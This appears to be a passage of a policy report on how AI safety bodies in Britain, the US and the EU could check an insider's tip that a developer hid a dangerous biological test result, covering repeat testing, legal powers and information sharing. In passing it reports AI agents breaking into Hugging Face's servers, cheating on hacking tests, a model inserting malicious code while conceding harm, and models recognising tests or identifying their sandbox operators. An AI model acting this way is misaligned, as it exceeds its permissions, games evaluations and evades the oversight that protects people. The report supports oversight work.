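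An alarming score may also overstate what a model can do. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. A model can get a high mark by finding the answers instead of solving the problems, as OpenAI's agents tried to do on Hugging Face's servers. The transcript, which records each step the model took, would usually show which it did.

A tip may concern how a company uses a model internally. For example, the company may have published a rule that a person must approve every change the model makes to the company's code, but only the logs show whether anyone does. Such a tip is mostly about people and permissions, so an expert in computer systems may be more useful than someone who tests models.

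If a tip says that a model's weights were stolen, officials who find a suspected copy can ask the company for a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the original file. If the copy's fingerprint matches, the files are almost certainly identical. If it differs, the copy may still be stolen, because even slight retraining or compression would change the fingerprint. Officials would then have to compare the weights directly, or compare the two models' answers. If the tip says instead that the weights are badly guarded, there may be no copy to find, and officials need to see who can download the file. They shouldn't try to break in to prove it, because computer-crime law may apply to them too.

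A tip about an unreported incident is easier to check if the incident had a victim. Hugging Face had evidence of the break-in before it knew whose models were responsible, and officials could have compared that evidence with a tip from an OpenAI insider. A near miss may leave no trace outside the company. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the British government will look at how it could identify near misses and get them reported.

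AISI has investigated one case of a model acting against intent, because it happened during AISI's own testing. In July, Anthropic's Mythos 5, running as an agent, tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. Officials therefore can't check a tip about such behaviour by asking the model what it would do.

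They also need to run the test many times. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs, officials who run the test 50 times will probably never see it:

**0.99^50 ≈ 0.61**

A source who attaches one alarming transcript may be describing a real problem that a short test would not reproduce. If the behavior appears in about 1% of runs, testers who run the model 50 times have a 61% chance of missing it. They would need about 300 runs to reduce that chance to 5%.

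### Why a repeat test may not settle the matter

If officials repeat Company A's biological test and get a reassuring result, the company's own result may still have been real. Companies test many versions of a model during training, and the version in the engineer's screenshots may be weeks older than the one officials can use. Further training could have made the model safer or more capable.

The tools may differ too. A model with a web browser and biological design software may manage a task that it fails without them. Testers also usually cap how much computing an AI agent may use, and AISI found that raising the cap changes both the measured capability and how fast the best models appear to improve. If Company A let its model work on a task for ten hours and officials stopped it after one, a low score would be weak evidence against the insider's claim.

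Safeguards can hide a capability completely. If officials reach the model through the same service as customers, the filters may block every dangerous question, and the test will measure the filters rather than the model's capability. Company A could fairly reply that customers will never use the model without the filters, but filters that work today may not keep working. In November AISI said current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If Company A published the weights, customers could also change the model. AISI tested protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. Removing the material worked, but someone might be able to undo the effect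 by training the model further.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues reported in October 2026 that Mythos 5 frequently reasons that the people it targets are simulated. If a model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested, officials learn little about how it will behave with customers. This also makes versions hard to compare, even for people who have both. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

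A repeat test that finds nothing worrying is therefore weaker evidence than one that does. Suppose, as estimated earlier, that the Company A claim has a 40% chance of being true. If the company did get a worrying result, officials using a different version might have a 50% chance of getting one too. If the tip is false, they might still have a 10% chance of getting one, because the model could be dangerous without anyone at the company having noticed.

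Out of 100 such tips, 40 would be true and 60 false. Officials would get a clean result for 20 of the true tips and 54 of the false ones, so a clean result would lower the probability that a tip is true from 40% to 27% (20 of 74). They would get a worrying result for the other 20 true tips and 6 false ones, which would raise the probability to 77% (20 of 26).

With the exact version and the same tools, officials might reproduce a real result 90% of the time. If their test found nothing, there would then be only 4 true tips for every 54 false ones, so the chance that the tip was true would be about 7%. These rates are guesses, but they show why access to the right version can matter more than a better test.

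### A checking plan for Company A

Suppose Company A has published its safety report ahead of the release and has lent the AI safety body a version of the model for routine testing. Officials don't know whether this is the version in the screenshots.

On day three the intake officer shows the originals to one biologist and one test engineer. None of them should upload the screenshots to a website that claims to detect fakes, because that would give a stranger copies. Looking for signs of editing is worth an hour, but a good forgery may have none, and a genuine screenshot may have lost its hidden data when the source cropped it.

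Checking the arithmetic may be more useful. If the test has 150 questions that count equally, one run can score 61.3% (92 correct) or 62.0% (93 correct), but not 61.5%. Company A may have averaged several runs, so the intake officer should ask the source about that before anyone calls such a score fake. Staff who tested the company's earlier models may also know how it names its versions. The intake officer can ask them for a list of past names without mentioning the tip.

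On day four the biologist compares the screenshots with the safety report. The test may appear in the report under another name, or the report may cover only versions made after a certain date. An omission is more suspicious if Company A reported the same test for its previous model. The biologist should also look for averages that hide a bad result. If the model scored 10% on nine tests and 60% on the tenth, the average would be 15%. A report that gave only the average would be accurate but would omit the 60% score, which is the important one.

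The engineer starts the repeat test the same day. AISI describes a common quick method in which testers ask a model hundreds of questions and mark the answers automatically. The body should use its own questions, since asking for the company's would reveal the tip. It should run them several times, with a generous computing allowance, and with the filters off if the body's version of the model allows that. The biologist should read a sample of the answers, because automatic marking may give high scores to advice that sounds right but would fail in a laboratory. An experiment in which volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model would provide better evidence, but four days is too short for one.

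If the model runs on Company A's servers, the company may be able to see the questions, so the repeat should look like the biological testing the body does on every new model. Officials must also keep the tip out of the test environment. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite countermeasures. If the test engineer named a folder "Company A tip", the model might mention it in a transcript that the company could read.

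On day seven the specialists might report that the screenshots look consistent, that the safety report doesn't mention the test, and that the model gave worrying answers in two of five runs. They should give the panel a separate probability for each part of the claim, because the panel might want to act on a dangerous model even if the company had hidden nothing. Unless Company A hands over its records, officials on day ten will probably still not know:

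- whether Company A ever ran the test in the screenshots
- whether it ran the test again and got a clean result
- whether the version it is releasing is the one officials tested
- why it left the result out
- how much the answers would help someone with little laboratory training
- whether anyone inside the company has already misused the model

The safety body could use the company's records to answer the first three questions and perhaps the fourth. Better technology may eventually make the records easier to trust. The Cabinet Office plans to support "AI verification", a new field in which researchers look for ways to check claims about how companies build and test their systems, but in October it had not yet announced the details.

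### Staff, computers and access

The Company A plan requires a biologist, a test engineer and access to a model the public can't use, all within three days. Other tips would need experts in hacking, model behaviour or computer security. The SEC wasted a good tip about Bernard Madoff's fraud because nobody on the case understood the subject.

Some of these people need security clearance before they can read hazardous biological material or work with intelligence agencies. Vetting can take months, so a body that starts it when a tip arrives will miss the deadline.

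The body also needs people on call, because a 40-hour week covers less than a quarter of the hours in which a tip could arrive. If nobody is on call more than one week in four, it needs four people for each subject. Covering four subjects (biology and chemistry, hacking, model behaviour, and computer security) would take 16 people, who could do other work when no tip was urgent.

The body needs its own secure computers to store evidence and run tests, and attackers could target them. The Straits Times reports that Britain's Prime Minister told MPs there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry in November. The body also needs access to the model it wants to test. The annual report of DSIT, AISI's former department, mentions the July 2025 launch of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. A machine like that could run models with published weights,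 but it could not run Company A's model unless the company handed over the weights.

Standing access to unreleased models is harder to secure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite reports that the White House asked the leading companies in September to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days. If the Company A tip had arrived at the start of those 17 days, the model would have been on sale for a week before AISI could test it.

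AISI has also had to pause its highest-risk hacking tests because of a safety problem of its own, the Mythos 5 incident. It used the pause to tighten internet controls and add live monitoring. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could not resume most testing until around 1 October. For part of September, AISI had therefore paused the tests relevant to a tip about a new model's hacking ability. A body should decide in advance who could run an urgent test during such a pause, and under what controls.

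### What the existing bodies have

AISI is the best equipped of the three main bodies to test a model. It says it has more than 100 technical staff, while The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported roughly 100 employees in total in May. The difference may come from recruitment or from how each counted. DSIT says AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models, and The Star reports that AISI found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested.

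AISI also has more money than its American counterpart, CAISI. ABC News reports that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which implies about $80 million for AISI. In October the British government announced another £120 million for AISI, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give the period the money covers.

The same package includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. AISI might borrow the lab's biologists to check a tip like Company A's. But OpenAI and Anthropic will give the lab up to £200 million in credits to use their models, so it will depend on two of the companies that tips are most likely to concern. AISI would need to keep its request from the lab's managers.

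If each specialist cost $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, CAISSI's $10 million budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. ABC News calls the centre tiny and reports that staff have left. It may also lose its most experienced people. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of its senior officials. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, which would make its position more secure.

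Before the EU AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, 40 of its 140 staff in Brussels worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of european commissions ai office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people in the two units that deal with compliance and the most advanced models, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. Even then, the two units would have fewer than the 160 people that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models. Pour Demain also found that the planned staff and budget look inadequate, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

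Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had attracted good researchers, including one from AISI, but had not yet hired a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. The Office may have filled both posts since.

| Body | Staff | Money | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff | About $80 million a year, plus £120 million over an unstated period | Voluntary; interrupted for 17 days in autumn 2026 |
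| US CAISSI | ABC News calls it tiny | $10 million a year | Voluntary |
| EU AI Office | 71 in the two main units; about 40 more posts in 2027 | Part of the European Commission's budget | The Commission can demand it where necessary |

A 16-person on-call rota would take less than a sixth of AISI's technical staff, but 40% of the AI Office's 40 safety specialists. The AI Office could share the work by using the same on-call expert for hacking and computer security. CAISI probably could not staff the rota without giving up much of its other work. It can share some testing with AISI, as it did in July when the two assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

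### Outside evaluators

A body with too few specialists can hire evaluators from companies, universities and non-profit groups. AISI has worked with the security firm Irregular to study how computing budgets affect hacking tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes and independent evaluators also use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. An outside team that knows Inspect could run the body's test without rebuilding it.

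Many evaluators depend on AI companies for work and access to models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. A vendor that hopes for another contract from Company A has a reason to avoid finding anything embarrassing, and its staff may have friends at the company.

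The Federation proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, funded by fees from companies that choose to join. This would stop a company from picking a friendly auditor, but a company that disliked its results might leave and stop paying. The proposal is designed for routine audits, and in a tip case the clearinghouse would be one more organisation that knew which company the government was examining.

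Every additional reader increases the risk for the source. The three panel members, the intake officer's deputy, the biologist and the test engineer might already know about the Company A tip. An evaluator that assigned four testers and a manager would raise the number from six to eleven. The five new people might not have the same duty of secrecy as officials, and the evaluator's contract with Company A might require it to disclose such work.

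The body can avoid much of this risk by giving evaluators a task that doesn't reveal the tip. For example, it could collect answers to biological questions from five companies' models, remove the names, and ask an outside biologist to rate how dangerous each answer is. The biologist would learn only that the government is interested in biological risks. An experienced tester might recognise a model from its style, so the body should mix in answers from older models. This approach wouldn't work for a tip about badly guarded weights, because a security expert can't judge a company's network without seeing how it is built.

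Officials should agree contracts before they need them. A contract should name the people who may do the work, require them to declare ties to AI companies, and forbid them to tell a company about a request. It should also specify who will answer the phone at weekends. If the body still has to show the engineer's screenshots to an outside biologist, the intake officer should first tell the engineer the biologist's name and ask for consent, because the two may know each other.

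## Getting evidence from the company

By day seven the specialists may know that a version of Company A's model gives worrying answers. Only the company's records can show whether the company got the result in the engineer's screenshots and what it did next. The table lists seven ways to get such evidence, in order of force. The speeds are estimates that assume the company doesn't go to court.

| Power | What it yields | Speed | Safeguard | How a company might resist |
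|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary question | Whatever the company chooses to give | Hours to days | Wording that doesn't reveal the tip | Decline, or answer narrowly |
| Preservation notice | No evidence yet, but the records survive | Same day | An end date and a list of record types | Call a deletion routine, or object to the cost |
| Binding information request | Lists of tests, scores, logs, drafts | Days to weeks | A stated legal basis and a way to challenge it | Ask for more time, or send thousands of irrelevant pages |
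| Compelled interview | Who knew about a result, and why they left it out | Days to weeks | A lawyer for the witness, and limits on using the answers against them | Send the company's lawyer to listen |
| Access to the model and its logs | A test of the exact version | Days to weeks | Secure computers, and experts with no ties to the company | Supply an older, slower or filtered version |
| On-site inspection | Original records and unrehearsed answers | Same day, once inspectors arrive | A written scope, and a judge's approval if the company refuses entry | Keep inspectors waiting, or store the data elsewhere |
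| Search under warrant | Devices and files, before anyone deletes them | Hours to carry out, days or weeks to prepare | A judge, and a separate team to remove lawyers' letters | Challenge the warrant in court |

Stronger powers usually produce better evidence, but they take longer to prepare and make it more obvious that somebody has talked.

### From a question to a search

A company in the United States may decline to answer a federal agency's voluntary question, but it is a crime to knowingly give the agency a materially false statement, even if the agency had no power to demand an answer. For example, if CAISSI asked Company A for all its biological test results, the company could refuse, but its executives would risk prosecution if it sent a list it knew was incomplete and said it was complete.

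A preservation notice is an order not to delete or alter specified records, logs or model versions. AI companies regularly overwrite old versions of their models, so the version in the screenshots could disappear without anyone meaning to hide it. In August, state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents. Even a request without legal force can help, because a company that deletes records after receiving one will struggle to claim the deletion was routine. Under federal law, destroying records to obstruct a matter within an agency's jurisdiction is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The notice should cover a whole category of tests, because naming the missing result would reveal the tip.

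Interviews are the best way to learn why Company A left the result out, but also the most dangerous for the source. Officials should interview all eight people who saw the result, and some colleagues who didn't, for about the same length of time and with the same questions. They should never ask whether anyone contacted the government, because the engineer who sent the tip would have to lie or admit it. Witnesses should be able to bring a lawyer who doesn't work for the company, because if one company lawyer attends every interview, the company will learn what each person said.

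An inspector can see a drug factory's machines by visiting it, but an AI company's evidence may be on rented servers in another country. The inspector needs an account with read-only access to the test logs, and an employee to explain how the company names its files. Without a right to both, an inspector who visits Company A's office might learn little beyond what its lawyers say.

American inspectors need a warrant if a company refuses to let them in. The Supreme Court decided this in 1978, after an Idaho business owner turned away a workplace-safety inspector. The Court accepted that an agency could get such a warrant with less evidence than the police need. It also made exceptions for industries with a long history of close regulation, such as gun dealing, but AI development has no such history.

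A criminal search warrant requires evidence of a crime, so officials can't get one for a danger that breaks no law. An anonymous tip can support a warrant if officials confirm enough of it themselves. An anonymous letter had accused an Illinois couple of selling drugs, and in 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the search of their home because the police had first confirmed travel plans that the letter predicted. The specialists' repeat test and their comparison with the safety report could similarly help confirm the tip about Company A.

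Officials must also keep to what the order covers. In 2015 the EU's highest court annulled two inspection orders against Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company. European Commission officials had gone into an earlier inspection knowing about a separate complaint that the order for that inspection did not mention, and they had found documents about it. An AI safety body with several tips about one company could make the same mistake by briefing its inspectors on all of them.

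### Legal privilege

Legal privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, but not the underlying facts. Company A could withhold a lawyer's memo about the biological test, but not the score. The company might try to shield the results of the next test by having its lawyers commission it, because in an American court, work that lawyers order in expectation of a lawsuit can get some protection.

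The safety body should first request logs, scores and the model's answers, which are records from engineers' ordinary work. Drafts of the safety report would show more about the company's motives, but they may include lawyers' comments. If the company withholds any documents, it should list each one's date, author and recipients, and a lawyer from outside the investigation should settle disputes.

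Britain and the United States generally protect advice from a company's own staff lawyers. The Court of Justice has refused to protect it in EU competition cases since 1982, and confirmed this in 2010. No court has yet decided whether the same rule applies under the AI Act.

### Articles 91, 92 and 101 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Office has three of the seven powers: it can ask, demand information, and get access to a model. The European Commission's *Article 91* allows it to begin with a "structured dialogue" with the company or go straight to a formal request. The request can cover the technical and safety documents that the Act requires, and anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. It must state its legal basis and purpose, what the company must supply, the deadline, and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Office could state that its purpose is to check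 how the company evaluates serious risks, without mentioning a tip.

Article 91 sets no minimum time for an answer. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedure, a company may ask for an extension before the deadline passes, and the Commission must consider whether the delay would harm the investigation. For Company A, the Commission could set a three-day deadline and defend it by pointing to the release date.

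The independent scientists on the AI Act's scientific panel, which advises the Commission, can also start the process. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a simple majority of the panel can issue an alert that allows the Commission to use its powers. A third of the members can authorise a request for information. Going through the panel suits a general technical worry better than a tip, because the members would need to be told what the worry was.

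The European Commission's *Article 92* says the AI Office may test the model itself if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk at EU level. The second ground would let it test Company A's model without waiting for an unsatisfactory answer. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. This takes time, and the Office should not mention the source during the consultation.

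Under the July regulation, the Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access the company's employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what officials do, so Company A couldn't read their questions. Outside experts must declare their interests, and the Commission must look at their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A company may object to an expert it considers biased.

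These provisions don't let the Commission compel an interview or enter an office. If Company A left the result off its list, officials would have to find it through the model's hosting systems or persuade a second insider to talk. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter whose signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power.

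Article 101 covers fines, which proceed in five steps:

1. The Commission opens proceedings.
2. It sends the company its preliminary findings.
3. The company gets at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and may ask to see the file.
4. The Commission decides whether to impose a fine, and how large.
5. The company may go to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

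The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. The same maximum applies whether the company breaks a safety duty, ignores a request, gives a misleading answer or refuses access to a model. The Commission could therefore fine Company A for hiding the test without having to prove that the model was dangerous, but it must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It normally has five years to impose the fine, and each new request restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years.

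The Commission could not fine Company A before the release, but the prospect of a fine might persuade the company's lawyers to send the result. The Commission can also order an urgent restriction before it opens proceedings if it has prima facie evidence of a breach. The company's own test record would be the best evidence.

The third step is risky for a source. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file without redactions, but must not pass its contents to the company. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, if disclosure would do more harm than good. The regulation treats anyone who volunteers documents as having agreed that the company's side may see them, and it has no separate rule for whistleblowers. If the engineer's screenshots became part of the case, Company A's lawyers might therefore see them. The AI Office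 should tell sources this before they upload anything, and build the case file from the company's answers.

### How the Commission has used these powers

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill. In May, OpenAI offered it access to a new model, but the Commission and Anthropic had not yet discussed access after four or five meetings, according to Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it got access to Anthropic's Mythos, if needed, once its powers began (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

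The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions.

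The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline a simple request, and the Commission must adopt a formal decision to compel an answer. Article 91 makes no such distinction, so a company that treated the letter as optional would risk a fine under Article 101 for failing to comply.

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents led the Commission to ask more pointed questions. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public, according to Euronext, and later handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and made formal requests. Uuk adds that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports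 that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

In early December a spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission was therefore still studying answers more than four months after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. That pace may be reasonable for a case that could end in a large fine, but it doesn't show that Article 91 can produce a missing test result in a week.

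Lawyers also doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Company A would find the exemption harder to use, since its model is about to go on sale. Some duties also start before release. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a company must tell the Commission once it knows that a model it is building will be among the most advanced.

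### Companies based abroad

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A company from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there, who can receive and answer requests. If the company refuses to cooperate, the Commission may struggle to collect a fine, but it can restrict sales of the model in the EU, a market of about 450 million people. The Commission has much less leverage over a model that an American company uses only in its offices in the US.

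Britain would start from a weaker position because, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes, companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British jurisdiction. A company's London office may help, but only if the law is clear. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the Serious Fraud Office couldn't use its existing power to make KBR's American parent company hand over documents held abroad. The parent did no business in Britain, although a subsidiary did. Parliament could write a wider power for AI, which should explicitly cover records on foreign servers.

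Even a clear power can fail against a company with little to lose. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring an information request under the Online Safety Act. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in an American court, refused to pay. A frontier developer with British staff and customers would probably be more careful, but might still argue that American secrecy or export rules stop it from handing over a model's weights. Officials could avoid that argument by testing the model on the company's own servers, with a right to see the logs.

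### Bodies without powers

Besides routine lists of dangerous-capability tests, AISI and CAISI's voluntary testing agreements could include promises that the company will keep its logs for a year and confirm which version it plans to release. The company could still withdraw, but a sudden refusal to supply the usual list would be informative.

AISI can also refer the matter to an authority that can compel evidence. If the omission makes Company A's safety report misleading under SB 53, California's Attorney General can investigate and issue subpoenas. If the company sells its models in the EU, the AI Office can use Article 91. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive may also have useful powers. Its inspectors can enter workplaces, copy records and require people to answer questions, though prosecutors can't use the answers against the person who gave them. There is no public sign that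 it has ever used these powers on an AI test, and Company A would probably argue that they don't apply. The inspectors would also need someone from AISI with them to understand the records.

Referral works best if officials have agreed on it beforehand. The person who receives the call should already know what a dangerous-capability test is, how quickly a letter can go out and who can sign it. If officials in the two offices have never spoken, they could easily spend Company A's ten days deciding which office should handle the case.

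### The request to Company A

If officials wait for the specialists' report on day seven before writing to the company, they will get the answer too late. The intake officer should draft a general request on day three, ask the engineer for consent, and have it sent on day four to Company A and at least four other developers. It could read:

> For each model you plan to release this year, please list every chemical and biological test since June, with the date, model version and score of each run. Mark any result that your safety report omits and explain the omission. Please keep all logs, model outputs and drafts for 12 months. A senior executive should sign the answer, which is due in 72 hours.

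The request contains no test name, score or date from the tip. It should go to every developer at the same time, from the office that normally writes to them. By the earlier estimate, asking five companies would halve the probability Company A assigns to each objector being the source, to about 12%. The AI Office could hide the tip further by sending the request as a follow-up to its August letters, which more than 30 companies received.

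Company A might answer that it got the worrying result in June and a clean one in August, after more training. Officials would then ask for the logs of both runs. If the company listed the worrying result but gave no good explanation for it, officials would have the evidence from the company itself and could leave the engineer's screenshots out of the case.

The company might also leave the result off the list. Suppose the specialists' repeat test has raised the probability that the tip is true to 77%, and that 30% of companies hiding a result would also hide it in a signed answer. Of 100 such tips, 77 would be true and 23 false. The result would be missing from the list for about 23 of the true tips, and for all 23 false ones because it doesn't exist. If the result is missing, the probability that the tip is true would therefore fall to about 50%, which is too high to close the case. The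 next request should ask all five developers for the raw logs of their biological tests over a whole month, because a request for one day's logs could expose the engineer.

If a company says that 72 hours is too short, officials could offer more time on condition that the company delays the release by the same number of days. AISI and CAISSI could only propose this, but a company with nothing to hide would lose little by accepting, and a refusal would be a reason to refer the case immediately.

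If the institute had the power to compel an answer, this request would probably produce the list by day seven. The logs might arrive before the release, but an explanation of who decided to omit the result almost certainly would not. An institute with no powers would have to hope that the company answered truthfully, even if the truth was embarrassing.

### Should the institute that tests models also investigate?

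The argument against having the same officials test models and collect evidence is that AISI relies on companies' goodwill for access to unreleased models. Companies lend models for testing because they want help finding faults. If the testers might later serve a preservation notice, a company's lawyers could advise it to give AISI less access, give it later, and put fewer engineers on calls. The public would then lose some of the benefit of AISI's tests so that it could follow up perhaps a few tips a year.

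Aviation gives this argument some support. In 1976 the American aviation regulator handed its confidential reporting system to NASA, because pilots feared that the regulator would punish them for their reports. NASA removes the names before anyone else sees the reports, and has received more than two million. But those pilots were mostly admitting their own mistakes, whereas Company A's engineer is reporting a result that the company has kept to itself. A friendlier relationship between AISI and the company would not have revealed that result.

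The opposing argument is that cooperation is worth little if it ends when someone reports a danger. If AISI ignored the tip to protect its next test, it would keep its access to Company A by overlooking the kind of fact that access is meant to reveal. Insiders would also stop writing to AISI. Staying out of investigations does not guarantee access either. The 17-day interruption that Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe followed a White House request, not an AISI investigation.

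There is little direct evidence about how companies would respond to a body that both tests and investigates. The AI Office does both, and OpenAI offered it a model three months before the Office's powers began. OpenAI may have cooperated by choice, or because it knew the Commission would soon be able to require access. Neither company that received a formal request is known to have stopped talking to the Commission since, but both now face fines if they do.

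The fear of losing access is strongest where access is voluntary. If the law required developers to provide their models, Company A could not punish AISI by withholding the next one. It could still withdraw extras that make a test more useful, such as an early version or an engineer who explains the results. That loss seems tolerable, because AISI could still do a reasonable test without them. If AISI were too afraid of losing the extras to ask about a missing result, it couldn't protect anyone from any danger that result showed.

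One proposal is to create a separate regulator with the legal powers and have AISI advise it. The regulator would run the inbox, send requests to the company and decide what to do, while AISI would assess the technical evidence. This would avoid the conflict of interest that arose at Millstone, because nobody who negotiates for access to models would handle a tip. Companies could also keep an ordinary working relationship with AISI's testers.

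The division would be less complete in practice. Company A would know that AISI's biologists advise the regulator, and might be as guarded with them as with an investigator. A regulator with no specialists of its own could misunderstand a good tip, as the SEC did with Madoff. Passing questions between two offices could also delay an urgent case by days. Two full on-call rotas would need 32 specialists, and neither Britain nor the EU could easily spare that many.

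A separate regulator still seems the better choice for Britain, if it employs a few specialists and can borrow others by name within hours. The borrowed specialists should work only for the regulator until the case closes and tell their usual managers nothing about it. Until Parliament creates the regulator, AISI could give tips to a small team whose head does not report to the people responsible for model access. The regulator would also need powers from its first day to demand information and test models, or Britain would have two offices that depend on the same companies' goodwill.

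## Sharing the tip with other authorities

AISI can test Company A's model but can't demand the company's records. California's Attorney General can subpoena the records but would need help understanding them. Neither can make full use of the engineer's tip unless one shares information with the other. But each message adds people who could expose the engineer, so officials should agree in advance on what they may send and to whom.

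Most tips will concern only one or two of these authorities:

| Recipient | When to involve it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Someone has committed or is planning a crime, or a life is at risk | The suspect, the act and the time |
| Intelligence and cybersecurity agencies | Someone has stolen a model or is attacking a network | Technical traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints |
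| Health-security bodies | A model may help with a biological or chemical weapon | The type of threat and how much the model helps, usually without the company's name |
| Securities regulators | The company may have misled investors | The company's statement and the fact that contradicts it |
| Ministers | Only they can take the next step, such as calling another government | The decision, the deadline and how sure officials are |
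| AI bodies abroad | They have access to the model or a power that the first body lacks | The model version, the finding and the release date |

News of a delayed release could move a company's share price, so the body should forbid anyone who learns of a tip to trade in the company's shares.

### The source, the finding and the trade secrets

The engineer's message contains clues to the source's identity, a technical finding and some of the company's trade secrets. Officials should separate these three kinds of information before they send anything, because a recipient who needs one rarely needs the others.

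The intake officer should keep the source's identity, and clues to it such as the screenshots and the internal name of the test, in the identity file. Another authority should see this information only if the source agrees to that recipient and purpose, apart from the narrow exceptions for court orders and threats to life. Detectives who want to question the engineer can send their questions through the inbox.

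Officials can share the technical finding with any authority able to act on it. For Company A, the finding might be that the model gave dangerous biological answers in two of five runs. Officials should put it in their own words and base it on their own test if they can. They should leave out the answers themselves, which might help someone make a weapon.

Trade secrets, such as model weights and training methods, should go only to an authority that needs them for a specific task and has a legal duty to protect them. A health agency can prepare for a biological threat without knowing how Company A trained its model.

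Removing this much detail makes a tip harder to judge. Around 2000 an Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The Germans passed on reports of what he said but would not let American intelligence officers interview him. His story was false, but the US Secretary of State repeated it to the United Nations in February 2003.

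An authority that receives only AISI's summary could be misled in the same way. If AISI passes on anything based on the tip, it should explain in general terms how the source knows, what AISI has confirmed independently, and how likely it thinks the claim is. It should also give the engineer a reference number to quote in any later report to another authority. Otherwise California might treat a second message from the same engineer as independent confirmation.

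### What a sharing gateway should contain

A sharing gateway is a legal provision that lets one authority pass confidential information to another, usually with conditions. Britain already has two broad ones. The Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets anyone give information to the intelligence services for their work without breaching a duty of confidence, and the Crime and Courts Act 2013 does the same for the National Crime Agency. AISI could send a tip about stolen model weights to the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. But the 2008 Act also lets the intelligence services use information they receive for one function in any of their others, so AISI would have to negotiate tighter limits.

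California's SB 53 lets the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services pass insiders' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The Act lists risks to consider before sharing a report, including those to trade secrets and national security, but not the risk to the source. The listed recipients don't include foreign authorities, so the Attorney General has no clear way to share a report with AISI or the EU's AI Office.

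A gateway designed for tips should make officials do five things:

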